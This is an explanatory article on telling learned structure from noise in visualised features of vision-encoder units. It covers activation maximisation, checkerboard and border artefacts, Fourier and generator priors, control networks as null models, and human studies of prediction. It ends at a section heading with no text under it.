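# Interpreting visualised features of units in a trained vision encoder: how to tell learned structure from noise

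## Units, the pictures made of them, and three meanings of noise

A vision encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an image into lists of numbers for use in later tasks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) lists classification, object tracking and robot perception among those tasks, and studies four general-purpose encoders: DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules by which an encoder computes its numbers. It adjusts millions of internal settings until the output serves some purpose.

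To find out what training produced, researchers often pick a single number inside the encoder and make a picture of what increases it. Some of these pictures show a recognisable object, such as a dog's snout or a car wheel. Others look like television static or a texture with no name. Researchers can be wrong to treat the clear pictures as discoveries and the murky ones as failures.

### From pixels to units

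Each pixel in a grey-scale image can have a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For a square of three by three pixels, the encoder multiplies each of the nine values by a number called a weight and adds up the products. If the weights are −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right, a square that is black on the left and white on the right gives a sum of 3. An evenly grey square gives 0 because the two sides cancel. A square that is white on the left and black on the right gives −3, which a common rule then replaces with 0. The final value is called the activation, and here it is high wherever the image goes from dark to light, left to right.

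A convolutional network repeats this sum, with the same nine weights, at every position in the image. The resulting grid of activations is a channel. Channels that take the same input form a layer, and the next layer computes its own weighted sums from them. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) write the general form as *a* = *w*·*q* + *b*, where *q* is the list of activations in the previous layer, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The weights start as random numbers. After training, a sum deep in the network combines hundreds of inputs that are the results of earlier sums, and a reader can seldom tell from the weights alone what kind of image raises the total.

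A unit is either one such number or one channel averaged over all image positions, depending on the study. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of their pictures for whole channels, which ignores where in the image something appears. Using channels also leaves far fewer units to picture. A network can contain millions of position-by-position numbers, whereas InceptionV1, the classifier they studied, has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook. Distill, the journal that published much of the early work, put the whole network at around 10,000 distinct units.

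Vision transformers cut the image into patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and keep one list of numbers for each patch. In the model that *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) examines most closely, each list has 768 entries, except inside the feed-forward layer, which processes each patch separately and widens the list to 3,072. The counterpart of a channel is one entry, say the fortieth, read across all patches. Even a first-layer unit in a transformer can receive input from the entire image, whereas an early convolutional unit receives input only from a small window.

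The entry's position in the transformer also matters. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses "neuron" only for entries in the widened list in the feed-forward layer. Ghiasi and colleagues got clear pictures from that list, but mostly fine-grained, noise-like patterns from the keys, queries and values, the lists through which patches exchange information. Two studies of "units in layer 5" of the same encoder can therefore disagree completely about how legible those units are.

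### Two kinds of picture

Dataset examples are the real images, or patches cut from them, that activate a unit most strongly. A researcher runs a large photograph collection through the encoder, sorts the images by the unit's activation and displays the top few. The images are all realistic, and the researcher can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately. But photographs contain several things at once, so if the top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in Molnar's illustration, the unit may depend on the dog, the ball or both. The choice of collection can also affect the interpretation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from BERT, a language model, in which people gave the same internal direction very different meanings depending on which collection supplied the examples.

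Synthetic images come from activation maximisation, in which a program starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the unit's activation. A constraint usually keeps the image from looking too unnatural. This method can separate things that always occur together in photographs, so a ball may appear without a dog. However, it produces a single extreme example, which may not resemble any image the encoder receives in use.

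Synthetic images and dataset examples can each help correct a misreading of the other. Olah and colleagues show a unit whose synthetic image suggests the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they forced the search to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had its curves running the other way, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

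Some units respond strongly to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. Bağcı and colleagues show another example from the last layer of DINOv2, so polysemantic units are not confined to old classifiers. The usual explanation is that a network represents more things than it has units, so some things must share a unit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the unit's activation affect the network's behaviour for each of the unrelated things. Pictures can show what a unit responds to, but not whether it has this effect on behaviour.

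Synthetic images of polysemantic units are confusing. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that these images often mix unrelated objects, textures and patterns. An image of fur growing across a car door looks like nonsense even if training produced the unit's responses to both fur and car doors.

### Three meanings of "noise"

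When someone dismisses a picture as noise, they may mean that training left the unit's weights effectively random, so the unit has not learned to respond to anything in particular. Some image will still activate such a unit most. If the unit computes a single weighted sum, then among images of equal overall strength, that image is the one whose pixels are proportional to the weights. If the weights are random, so are the pixels. A search for the highest activation therefore always produces a picture, even when the unit has learned nothing.

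They may instead mean that the pattern is an artefact, caused by the method, the architecture or the selection of examples rather than by what the unit learned. Olah and colleagues report that a search without constraints fills the image with fine, high-frequency patterns. They say they do not fully understand the effect, but part of the cause seems to be that steps in the network that skip or merge positions leave a checkerboard in the signal that guides the search. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to show up underneath, so the same picture can contain both artefact and learned content.

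The remaining possibility is that the unit learned something people do not recognise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have any natural human description, and they call the study of such concepts underexplored. Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled, gives a poor count of unfamiliar concepts. *Learned Features* reports that it found no match for 193 of the 512 channels in a late layer of VGG, an older convolutional network, but the labels cover only about a thousand concepts and the method ignores negative activations. A channel can also go unmatched because it does nothing useful or because it detects something ordinary that nobody labelled.

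We can settle little from a unit's picture alone. For example, a hypothetical unit 212 might have a synthetic image that shows a grey field with faint diagonal stripes.

- **No learned preference.** Training barely moved the unit's weights. By chance they favour one diagonal slightly, and the smoothing built into the search merged the static into bands.
- **Artefact.** The unit responds to bicycle wheels. The stripes come from a layer that reads only every second position, and the search could raise the activation more easily with stripes than by assembling a wheel.
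- **Learned but unrecognised.** Many training images were scans of printed pages, whose ink dots leave a faint diagonal ripple. The unit separates scans from camera photographs, which helped during training, and no viewer would think to name it.

All three units produce the same image, and longer inspection will not tell them apart.

Real cases can be just as ambiguous. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute their noise-like pictures of keys, queries and values to many concepts sharing only 768 entries, which would make the units polysemantic and the patterns partly learned. But the pictures also look much the same in early and deep layers. Learned content usually changes a good deal with depth, so an artefact would explain the similarity at least as well.

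Even a blank picture is weak evidence that a unit is idle. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of static, although the search for the image that activates it most ends at a plain grey square. Suppose the unit's activation rises with the probability of an image under a model in which each pixel value varies independently around mid-grey. The most probable image is then uniform grey, which looks nothing like the static that activates the unit in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical sample from the model lies about √150,528, or 388, standard deviations from uniform grey.

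### Clear pictures with no learning behind them

The opposite error is to trust a picture because it is clear. Olah and colleagues also made pictures for random directions, which are mixtures of many units in random proportions. The network was trained, but training had not singled out any of these mixtures. The pictures still often looked interpretable, though less often than pictures of single units.

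Viewers also contribute to what they see in these pictures. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting them to a Rorschach test, in which people find their own expectations in inkblots. Colin and colleagues measured something close to this by showing people a synthetic image, nine dataset examples and heatmaps for features (here, combinations of units) from six encoders, then asking them to describe each feature and rate their confidence. DINOv2 drew the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, but came last for how well people's descriptions agreed with one another. It also came last in a companion test of whether people could point to where a feature would be active in a new image.

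Guarding against this requires a null model, an explicit account of what the results would look like if the claimed structure were absent. The right null model can be hard to identify. In a common test, people see images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new images excites it strongly. The baseline for this test should be higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly exciting images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, probably because they could rule out an answer from the weakly exciting images. An earlier study had scored ResNet-50 as more interpretable than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%, but the order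 reverses when each score is measured from its own baseline.

The usual way to build a null model for claims about learning is to use a control network, which matches the trained network except for one thing, such as its training, its labels or the order of its weights. The simplest example is an untrained network, still at its random starting weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found brain locations that seemed to predict emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

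The paper's proposed test computes a score for the finding in the trained network and in *B* control networks, then counts the number *k* of controls that score at least as high. The p-value, a measure of how easily the null model could produce such a result, is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). For unit 212, the score might be how much more strongly the unit responds to striped photographs than to plain ones. If none of 20 untrained networks scores as high, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, it is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the stripes are no evidence of learning. A researcher who noticed unit 212 while browsing 5,000 units must also pick the unit with the highest stripe score from each control network. Otherwise the test ignores the number of units searched, which is the error in the salmon example.

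Controls can change a conclusion. The paper tested whether a simple classifier could read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT. At every layer, the classifier did much better than random guessing, but its results were not detectably different from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, the middle layers did outperform the random copies, so the test does not reject every result.

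Depending on training is only one of the things a picture might get right. It may or may not predict how the unit responds to real images, and the network may or may not use what it shows. For unit 212, the explanations lead to different expectations:

| Question | No learned preference | Artefact | Learned but unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture depend on training? | No; untrained networks give similar stripes | Often not, if the method or architecture makes the stripes | Yes |
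| Does it predict responses to real images? | Possibly; random weights can favour stripes too | No; striped photographs leave the unit quiet | Yes; scans with the ripple excite it |
| Does the network use what it shows? | No | Not the stripes, though it may use the unit to detect wheels | Yes, unless other units do the same job |

No single test separates all three explanations. A comparison with untrained networks can fail to distinguish a unit that learned nothing from a wheel detector with a bad picture. A prediction test can succeed for a unit with random weights, because such a unit still responds more strongly to some inputs than others. Removing a unit may change nothing even when the network uses it, because other units can compensate.

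An untested picture can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues treat any description of a component as a hypothesis until someone has checked its predictions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. If a striped picture prompts someone to try unit 212 on scanned pages, they need a control network only when they claim that the unit learned to detect scans.

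## How the pictures are made and what the method adds

The stripes in the picture of unit 212 could come from the unit's weights or from the search used to make the picture. Each version of the search tends to produce its own patterns, and most of them would appear even if the unit had learned nothing.

### The search, step by step

Activation maximisation adjusts the image and leaves the network alone. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the basic form, which Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2009. The program starts from random pixels, runs them through the network and records the unit's activation *a*. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient. This is a list with one number per pixel, showing how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Finally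 it adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image *x*:

new *x* = *x* + ε · (gradient of *a* at *x*)

The researcher picks the step size ε by trial and error. The program repeats the cycle until the activation passes a threshold or it has completed a set number of steps.

The dark-to-light detector from the previous section has weights of −1, 0 and +1 from left to right. Without the rule that replaces negative sums with 0, its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient is the list of weights, whatever the image. If the image starts as an even grey of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the first step darkens the left column to 0.4 and lightens the right to 0.6, which raises the activation from 0 to 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white and the activation is 3, the highest possible.

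In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the search may stop at a local peak rather than the highest one. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts still often lead to similar images, even for units that respond to several kinds of thing. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that the picture shows everything the unit responds to.

The choice of what to maximise also affects the picture. If the unit is a channel averaged over all positions, ten small copies of a pattern raise the average more than one copy does, so the image fills with repeats. An image for a classifier's "bell pepper" output may contain several scattered pieces of pepper, and Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network ever learned the whole vegetable. The picture cannot show this, because adding pieces is the easiest way to raise the activation whether or not the network learned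 the whole. A high activation also does not make the content specific to the unit, since an image that maximises "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too.

### Grids, static and borders

Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, attributed part of the fine static in unconstrained images to layers that skip or merge positions. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how. A strided convolution computes its weighted sum only at some positions, such as every second one. Along a row of pixels, windows three pixels wide and two apart cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, while 2, 4 and 6 fall in one. If all the weights are equal and all the sums matter equally, pixels 3 and 5 get twice the gradient of their neighbours. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels get four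 times the gradient of others. The search changes those pixels four times as fast, which creates a grid unrelated to what the unit detects. Several strided layers can add grids at several scales.

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to the position that held it. Odena and colleagues believe that this causes a less orderly fine pattern. They also found checkerboards, even before training, in the output of image-generating networks that use the same operation in the forward direction, so a grid in a picture is not evidence of learning.

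Strides and pooling cannot fully explain the static, though. A standard vision transformer has no max pooling, and its patches do not overlap, so each pixel belongs to exactly one. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made ten images for each of a transformer's 1,000 class outputs and found far more fine detail in them than in photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Possible contributors include uneven learned weights within a patch and the sensitivity behind adversarial examples, images in which many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the network's output. Fel and colleagues note that networks trained to resist such examples show fewer of these patterns. Some of the static may therefore be something the trained network responds to, although it would hardly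 ever appear in a photograph.

Borders are another source of false content. A convolution window at the edge of an image extends past it, and networks commonly fill the missing pixels with zeros, which is called padding. When the dark-to-light detector is at the left border of an evenly white image, its left column falls on the zeros and its right column on white, so the sum is 3, the maximum, even though the image contains no edge. At the right border the sum is −3, which becomes 0. A search on this unit can therefore raise the activation by brightening the left margin, and a viewer may mistake the bright band for something the unit detects.

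Olah and colleagues add 16 pixels around the image before each step and crop them off afterwards to avoid edge artefacts, but they do not measure how common these artefacts are. In transformers, a band at the border can also be learned structure. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes features in early layers that are active in particular rows, columns or patches, because the network receives information about each patch's position.

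### Penalties and random shifts

The oldest remedy subtracts a penalty from the quantity that the search maximises. A common choice is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, a row of eight pixels that alternates between them has a total variation of 7. Four black pixels followed by four white ones have a total variation of 1, and so does a smooth ramp from black to white. The penalty pushes the search towards flat areas and slow changes, but it suppresses fine stripes along with static, even when the unit really detects the stripes.

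Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, and Olah and colleagues point out that this amounts to penalising finer patterns more heavily. Blurring also weakens real edges, but a bilateral filter preserves more of them because it blurs only across similar pixels. These remedies are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a total variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values, and random transformations to picture the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations using a few features from a large set.

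With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that over many steps the search raises the average activation across these versions. Black and white stripes one pixel wide swap places under a one-pixel shift, so their contributions cancel, while a blob 40 pixels wide hardly changes. Olah and colleagues shift by up to 16 pixels, rescale by up to 5%, rotate by up to 5 degrees and then shift again by up to 8 pixels. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, so fine detail survives better in the middle of the picture than near the corners.

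Shifting the image also reduces checkerboard patterns, because the grid lands on different pixels each time. But some learned units depend on exact position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners only when they fit the patch grid, not when they are split across patches. A search with large random shifts would put the corner where this feature doesn't respond in most steps, and could easily produce a blurred image.

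### Smoothness from the choice of coordinates

The program can change which numbers it adjusts instead of penalising fine patterns. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, and a wave of frequency *f* completes *f* cycles from one side of the image to the other. In the *Feature Visualization* recipe, the search adjusts the strengths of these waves, scaled so that a given step changes broad waves more than fine ones. For a unit that computes a single weighted sum, *a* = *w*·*x*, we can work out exactly what this method adds to the picture.

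As the previous section noted, such a unit responds more to *w* than to any other image with the same norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), so if its weights are random, the resulting picture is random pixels.

The search can instead adjust *z*, where the image is *x* = *Pz* and *P* multiplies each wave of frequency *f* by 1/*f* (ignoring overall brightness, which has frequency 0). The activation is then *w*·*Pz* = (*P*ᵀ*w*)·*z*, so its gradient with respect to *z* is always *P*ᵀ*w*. Starting from zero, any number of gradient steps gives a *z* proportional to *P*ᵀ*w*, and therefore an image proportional to *PP*ᵀ*w*. This applies the factor 1/*f* twice, so frequency 1 keeps its full strength while frequency 32 shrinks to 1/32², or 1/1,024. Random weights contain all frequencies in roughly equal amounts, so a few broad waves dominate the result, and the unit that gave static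 before now gives smooth clouds.

For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, the clouds typically excite the unit only about 6% as much as static of the same norm. A viewer who sees only the clouds cannot tell how weak the response is by comparison.

All of the smoothing comes from the factor 1/*f*. If *P* rewrites the image as waves without rescaling them, *PP*ᵀ changes nothing and the static returns. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing fine noise, but their pseudocode doesn't rescale the waves, so any smoothing must come from the random transformations or from details outside the pseudocode. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, divide each wave in the gradient by its frequency once per step, which for the weighted sum favours frequency 1 over frequency 32 by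 a factor of 32.

Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. The rescaling does not move the peaks of the activation, but it can change which peak the search reaches. They used 2,560 steps for their images, and the activation seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the choice of when to stop also affects the picture.

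Olah and colleagues treat colour in the same way. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured these correlations in the training images and rescaled the search to match. The algebra is the same, with the table of correlations in place of *PP*ᵀ. If every pair of colours had a correlation of 0.9, the method would multiply changes in brightness by 2.8 and changes in hue at constant brightness by 0.1. Random colour weights would then give a mostly grey picture with the muted tints of a photograph.

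For recent networks, even this boost to broad waves can be too weak. Fel and colleagues therefore fix the strength of every wave at its average in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and let the search adjust only the phases, which determine where the crests of the waves fall. Their method, MACO, scored better than the Fourier recipe on all their measures of realism. But like *Feature Visualization*, MACO can produce a natural-looking picture from a unit with no learned preference. The best phases for a weighted sum are those of *w*, so random weights give random phases, which look like clouds again when combined with the spectrum of a photograph. The balance of coarse and fine detail is also the same in every MACO picture, so a viewer can learn nothing about the unit from it.

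Fel and colleagues also measured the trade-off between how realistic the images are and how strongly they drive the model. With random crops and added noise, their images raised the class outputs of FlexiViT, a transformer, to about 5. Without either, the outputs reached 11.7, but the images were less like photographs, as measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of two sets of images, which rose from 208 to 325. The constraint can also be too tight. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph and exaggerates what a unit responds to in it, found MACO slightly noisier and lower in contrast than the Fourier version on InceptionV1.

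### Generators and diffusion models

A stronger image prior replaces the list of waves with a network trained to generate images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search adjusts the code, and the generator redraws the image at each step. If *J* is the table of how each pixel changes with each number in the code, a small step changes the image in proportion to *JJ*ᵀ times the ordinary gradient. The generator therefore takes the place of *P*, and the image can change only in ways the generator can produce. Random weights would then give whatever mixture of fur, leaves and sky happened to fit them best, instead of clouds.

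Olah and colleagues and Fel and colleagues both warn that when a generator is used to make the picture, nobody can cleanly separate its contribution from the unit's. How much such a picture looks like a photograph is its least informative property.

Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in stages, can serve as priors too. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single best image with a distribution of images. It samples each image *x* with probability proportional to *p*(*x*)·exp(β*s*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is the image's probability among natural images, *s*(*x*) is the activation it causes, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours high activation. Suppose 1% of photographs contain a wheel and give an activation of 3, while the rest give 0. Wheels then appear in 1% of the samples when β is 0, about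 17% when β is 1, and about 80% when β is 2.

This distribution is the closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all those with the same average activation. Zhou and colleagues prove this and check related predictions on an artificial two-dimensional example. At an average score of 7, their samples lay 0.51 from the original distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a hard cut-off that keeps only high-scoring points. The method's samples are more typical of what excites a unit than a single extreme image is. In practice, however, the method has to use a diffusion model in place of *p*, and the model's tendency to generate some things too often carries over to the samples. The samples also look like photographs even when β is 0, so their realism is not evidence about the unit.

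The starting image can matter as much as the prior. Szokalski and Modrzejewski searched for images that excite units inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Without a prepared starting image, the search produced high-frequency noise for every channel they tested. They got recognisable pictures when they started from an image generated while the same unit was amplified. They then tuned the settings by eye. For one feature, stronger transformations and an extra penalty turned a muddy texture into a clean cable-like shape that matched the dataset examples. The search may have escaped a poor local peak, as they suggest. But tuning for clear pictures would also make a meaningless unit look clearer, so the tuned settings need to be tested on a control network before clarity can be treated as evidence of learned structure.

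A clear picture may also show what a unit responds to at activations far above its normal range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski drove one channel to a maximum activation of around 14, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found that optimised images activated a model's predicted face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

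### Adjustments for transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues combined several of these remedies to get clear pictures from vision transformers. They added up a unit's activation over all patches, applied a light total-variation penalty and shifted the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction. They also changed its colours and contrast at random and added noise to every pixel, with the noise fading to nothing over 400 steps. Each step used eight such variants of the image. The search took at most 90 seconds, and they ran it on 38 models.

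Adding noise would not change the gradient of the weighted sum, which is *w* at every image. In a deep network, it averages the gradient over many nearby images, which weakens directions that raise the unit's activation only for one exact arrangement of pixels. The colour changes favour patterns that excite the unit in any tint, so the picture may understate a real preference for red.

The architecture also affects the pictures. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so activity in one entry can carry over to the same entry in the next layer. Ghiasi and colleagues caution that pictures of the same entry in different layers can therefore look alike. Zhu and Cangelosi found periodic dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers of the transformer ViT-B/16, and interpreted them as low-level texture and alignment with the patch grid. An untrained transformer has the same patch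 grid, so the stripes alone do not show that training produced them.

### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) aims to remove the repeated patterns and stray content that maximising activation tends to produce. Its method starts with reference images, which are random photographs of the class for a class output, or the crops of training images that most excite the unit for a unit inside the network. It then adjusts the synthetic image until activations in earlier layers have the same spread of values as they do for the references.

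To compare two spreads, the program sorts both and matches their values in order. Suppose a channel has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions in the synthetic image, and the reference values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest value gets the smallest reference as its target, the next smallest gets the next, and so the targets are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. The search then reduces the squared differences between the values and their targets. Ten copies of a dog's ear would produce too many high values in an ear channel, so the method discourages them unless the references have similarly many high values. For units inside the network, the program also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit, so grass behind a bird counts for little if the unit responds to the beak.

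Görgün and colleagues tested class images from five networks. They asked how often the network itself, and separately CLIP, assigned each image to the intended class. Results for two of the networks were:

| Images | ResNet50, by the network itself | ResNet50, by CLIP | ViT-L-32, by the network itself | ViT-L-32, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
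| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

The gap is large, but some of it probably reflects how each team ran the methods. Fel and colleagues tested MACO images made for a related network, ResNet50V2, on six other classifiers, which recognised between 82% and 97% of them. The two teams used different image sizes and network versions, and a method that works well when its designers run it can do badly when others do.

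VITAL also did better than competing methods in a study with 58 people, who rated how well images matched a class name or a set of strongly exciting crops, and described some images in their own words. Finding such images clear doesn't necessarily mean people can use them to predict a unit's response. For units inside the network, the comparison is also partly circular, because VITAL takes its reference statistics from the strongly exciting crops. If those crops happen to share grass and the weighting fails to remove it, the synthetic image will contain grass too. An ordinary synthetic image can expose a misleading set of dataset examples because the search doesn't use them, but VITAL loses much of that independence in making its images clearer.

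### Averages and top images

Neuroscientists cannot compute a gradient through a living brain, so they have long used reverse correlation. They show a cell many random stimuli, multiply each stimulus by the cell's response and average the results. The same procedure works on a network. If the stimuli are noise images whose pixels are independent and average zero, the result for a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights *w*, approaches a multiple of *w*. Plain activation maximisation gives the same picture.

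The method needs many stimuli. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the sampling error in the average is still as large as the true pattern after about 50,000 stimuli, so a noisy average may only mean that the experiment used too few. The average can also be blank for a unit with a clear preference, because a pattern and its photographic negative cancel out if the unit responds equally to both.

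Averaging photographs instead of static brings the clouds back. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, and the power of the photograph's waves falls roughly as 1/*f*². The weighted average then multiplies each wave in *w* by this factor, as *PP*ᵀ did. Random weights can therefore produce a smooth average of photographs.

Dataset examples avoid synthetic patterns, but selecting only the top few images can itself make them look alike. A common display shows the nine images that activate a unit most, for example from the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Suppose the unit's activation has a correlation of 0.5 with brightness, so that brightness accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and suppose both follow bell curves. The top nine images will average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean in activation, and so about 1.9 above the mean in brightness. The chance that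 all nine are brighter than average is almost 90%, compared with 1 in 512 for nine images picked at random.

Such correlations do not require training. Photographs differ from one another mostly in their broad areas of light and dark. If power falls as 1/*f*², the 48 broadest waves in a 224-by-224 image, out of about 50,000, account for roughly a third of the variation in a randomly weighted sum of its pixels. The top nine images for a unit with random weights will therefore tend to share something, such as a bright upper half or a dark centre. The same applies to colour, and a viewer who accepts agreement in brightness, tint or layout has several chances to find a theme. Making the same display for a unit with random weights shows how much agreement to expect from selection alone.

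The top nine images can also leave out most of what a unit does. Nguyen and colleagues note that these images may show only one of the several kinds that excite the unit. Zhou and colleagues add that images chosen by a cut-off tend to cluster just above it, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them and change how the unit is interpreted. Looking further down the ranking helps with both problems.

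In transformers, whole images can also be the wrong thing to rank. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16. If a unit's activation is 10 in one patch and 0 in the others, its average is about 0.05, so that image would rank below one with an activation of 0.1 in every patch. Ranking by the highest single patch fixes the order, but a viewer who sees the whole photograph still cannot tell which patch mattered. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that early features often respond in only a few patches, sometimes just one, and that whole images made them look uninterpretable. When the researchers also displayed the most active patches, they could interpret early features consistently. Patch rankings need checking too, because some transformers contain high-norm tokens, patches with unusually large internal values that may have little to do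 with what the patch shows.

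## Do the pictures predict what a unit responds to?

If the striped picture of unit 212 is accurate, someone who has seen it should be able to guess which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The two-choice test from the first section measures this, using one photograph that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. Each answer is right or wrong, so scoring the test doesn't require judging whether the picture looks meaningful. Random guessing is right 50% of the time.

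### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to run such a test on units in the middle of a network. They used channels of InceptionV1, with each channel's activation averaged over image positions. Ten participants saw two sets of nine pictures on opposite sides of the screen, one set that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The pictures were either synthetic images, made with the *Feature Visualization* recipe, or dataset examples. A control condition omitted these pictures.

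Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with dataset examples, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the dataset examples. Without either kind of image they were right about 50% of the time, so they could not work out the answer from the query photographs alone. Both kinds of image must therefore carry information about the unit.

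A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Participants again scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images, by 73% to 64% when they saw a single strongly activating picture and by 91% to 72% when they saw nine of each kind. Scores with synthetic images were ten percentage points lower than in the same set-up in the first experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain, although photographs did better both times. Participants did not score significantly higher on channels that looked especially interpretable than on randomly chosen ones.

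Photographs have an advantage in this test because the queries are photographs too. If a unit responds to dogs and its top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, a viewer who thinks it detects balls will still choose correctly whenever the query shows both. Borowski and colleagues reply that units receive natural images in practice, so responses to natural images are the ones worth predicting. This is reasonable if prediction is the goal, but a correct prediction does not show that the viewer knows which part of the image matters.

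The control by Colin and colleagues showed that viewers can also succeed by elimination. The pictures then help mostly by showing what the unit does not respond to.

### Covering part of a photograph

One argument for synthetic images is that they can show whether a unit responds to the dog or the ball. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a different pair of queries. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants picked the copy they thought activated the unit more. Both copies show the same scene, so recognising the general kind of photograph does not help.

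The study recruited 323 people online. Those who saw synthetic images chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no pictures. People who saw dataset examples, a mixture of dataset examples and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch were correct 66% to 67% of the time. Synthetic images therefore did not help people find the cause of a response any better than photographs did.

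People scored 60% without pictures, which shows that they can guess sensibly about a unit they know nothing about. A rule of always picking the copy with the main object uncovered scored 63%, as did a rule of picking the copy whose square hides the less varied pixels. With pictures, people scored only about four points higher than either rule.

The task was difficult partly because a square may cover only some of what a unit responds to, and the two copies sometimes produced similar activations. People did better when the activations differed more. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so inattention does not explain the weak results.

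### Nine networks, and less extreme photographs

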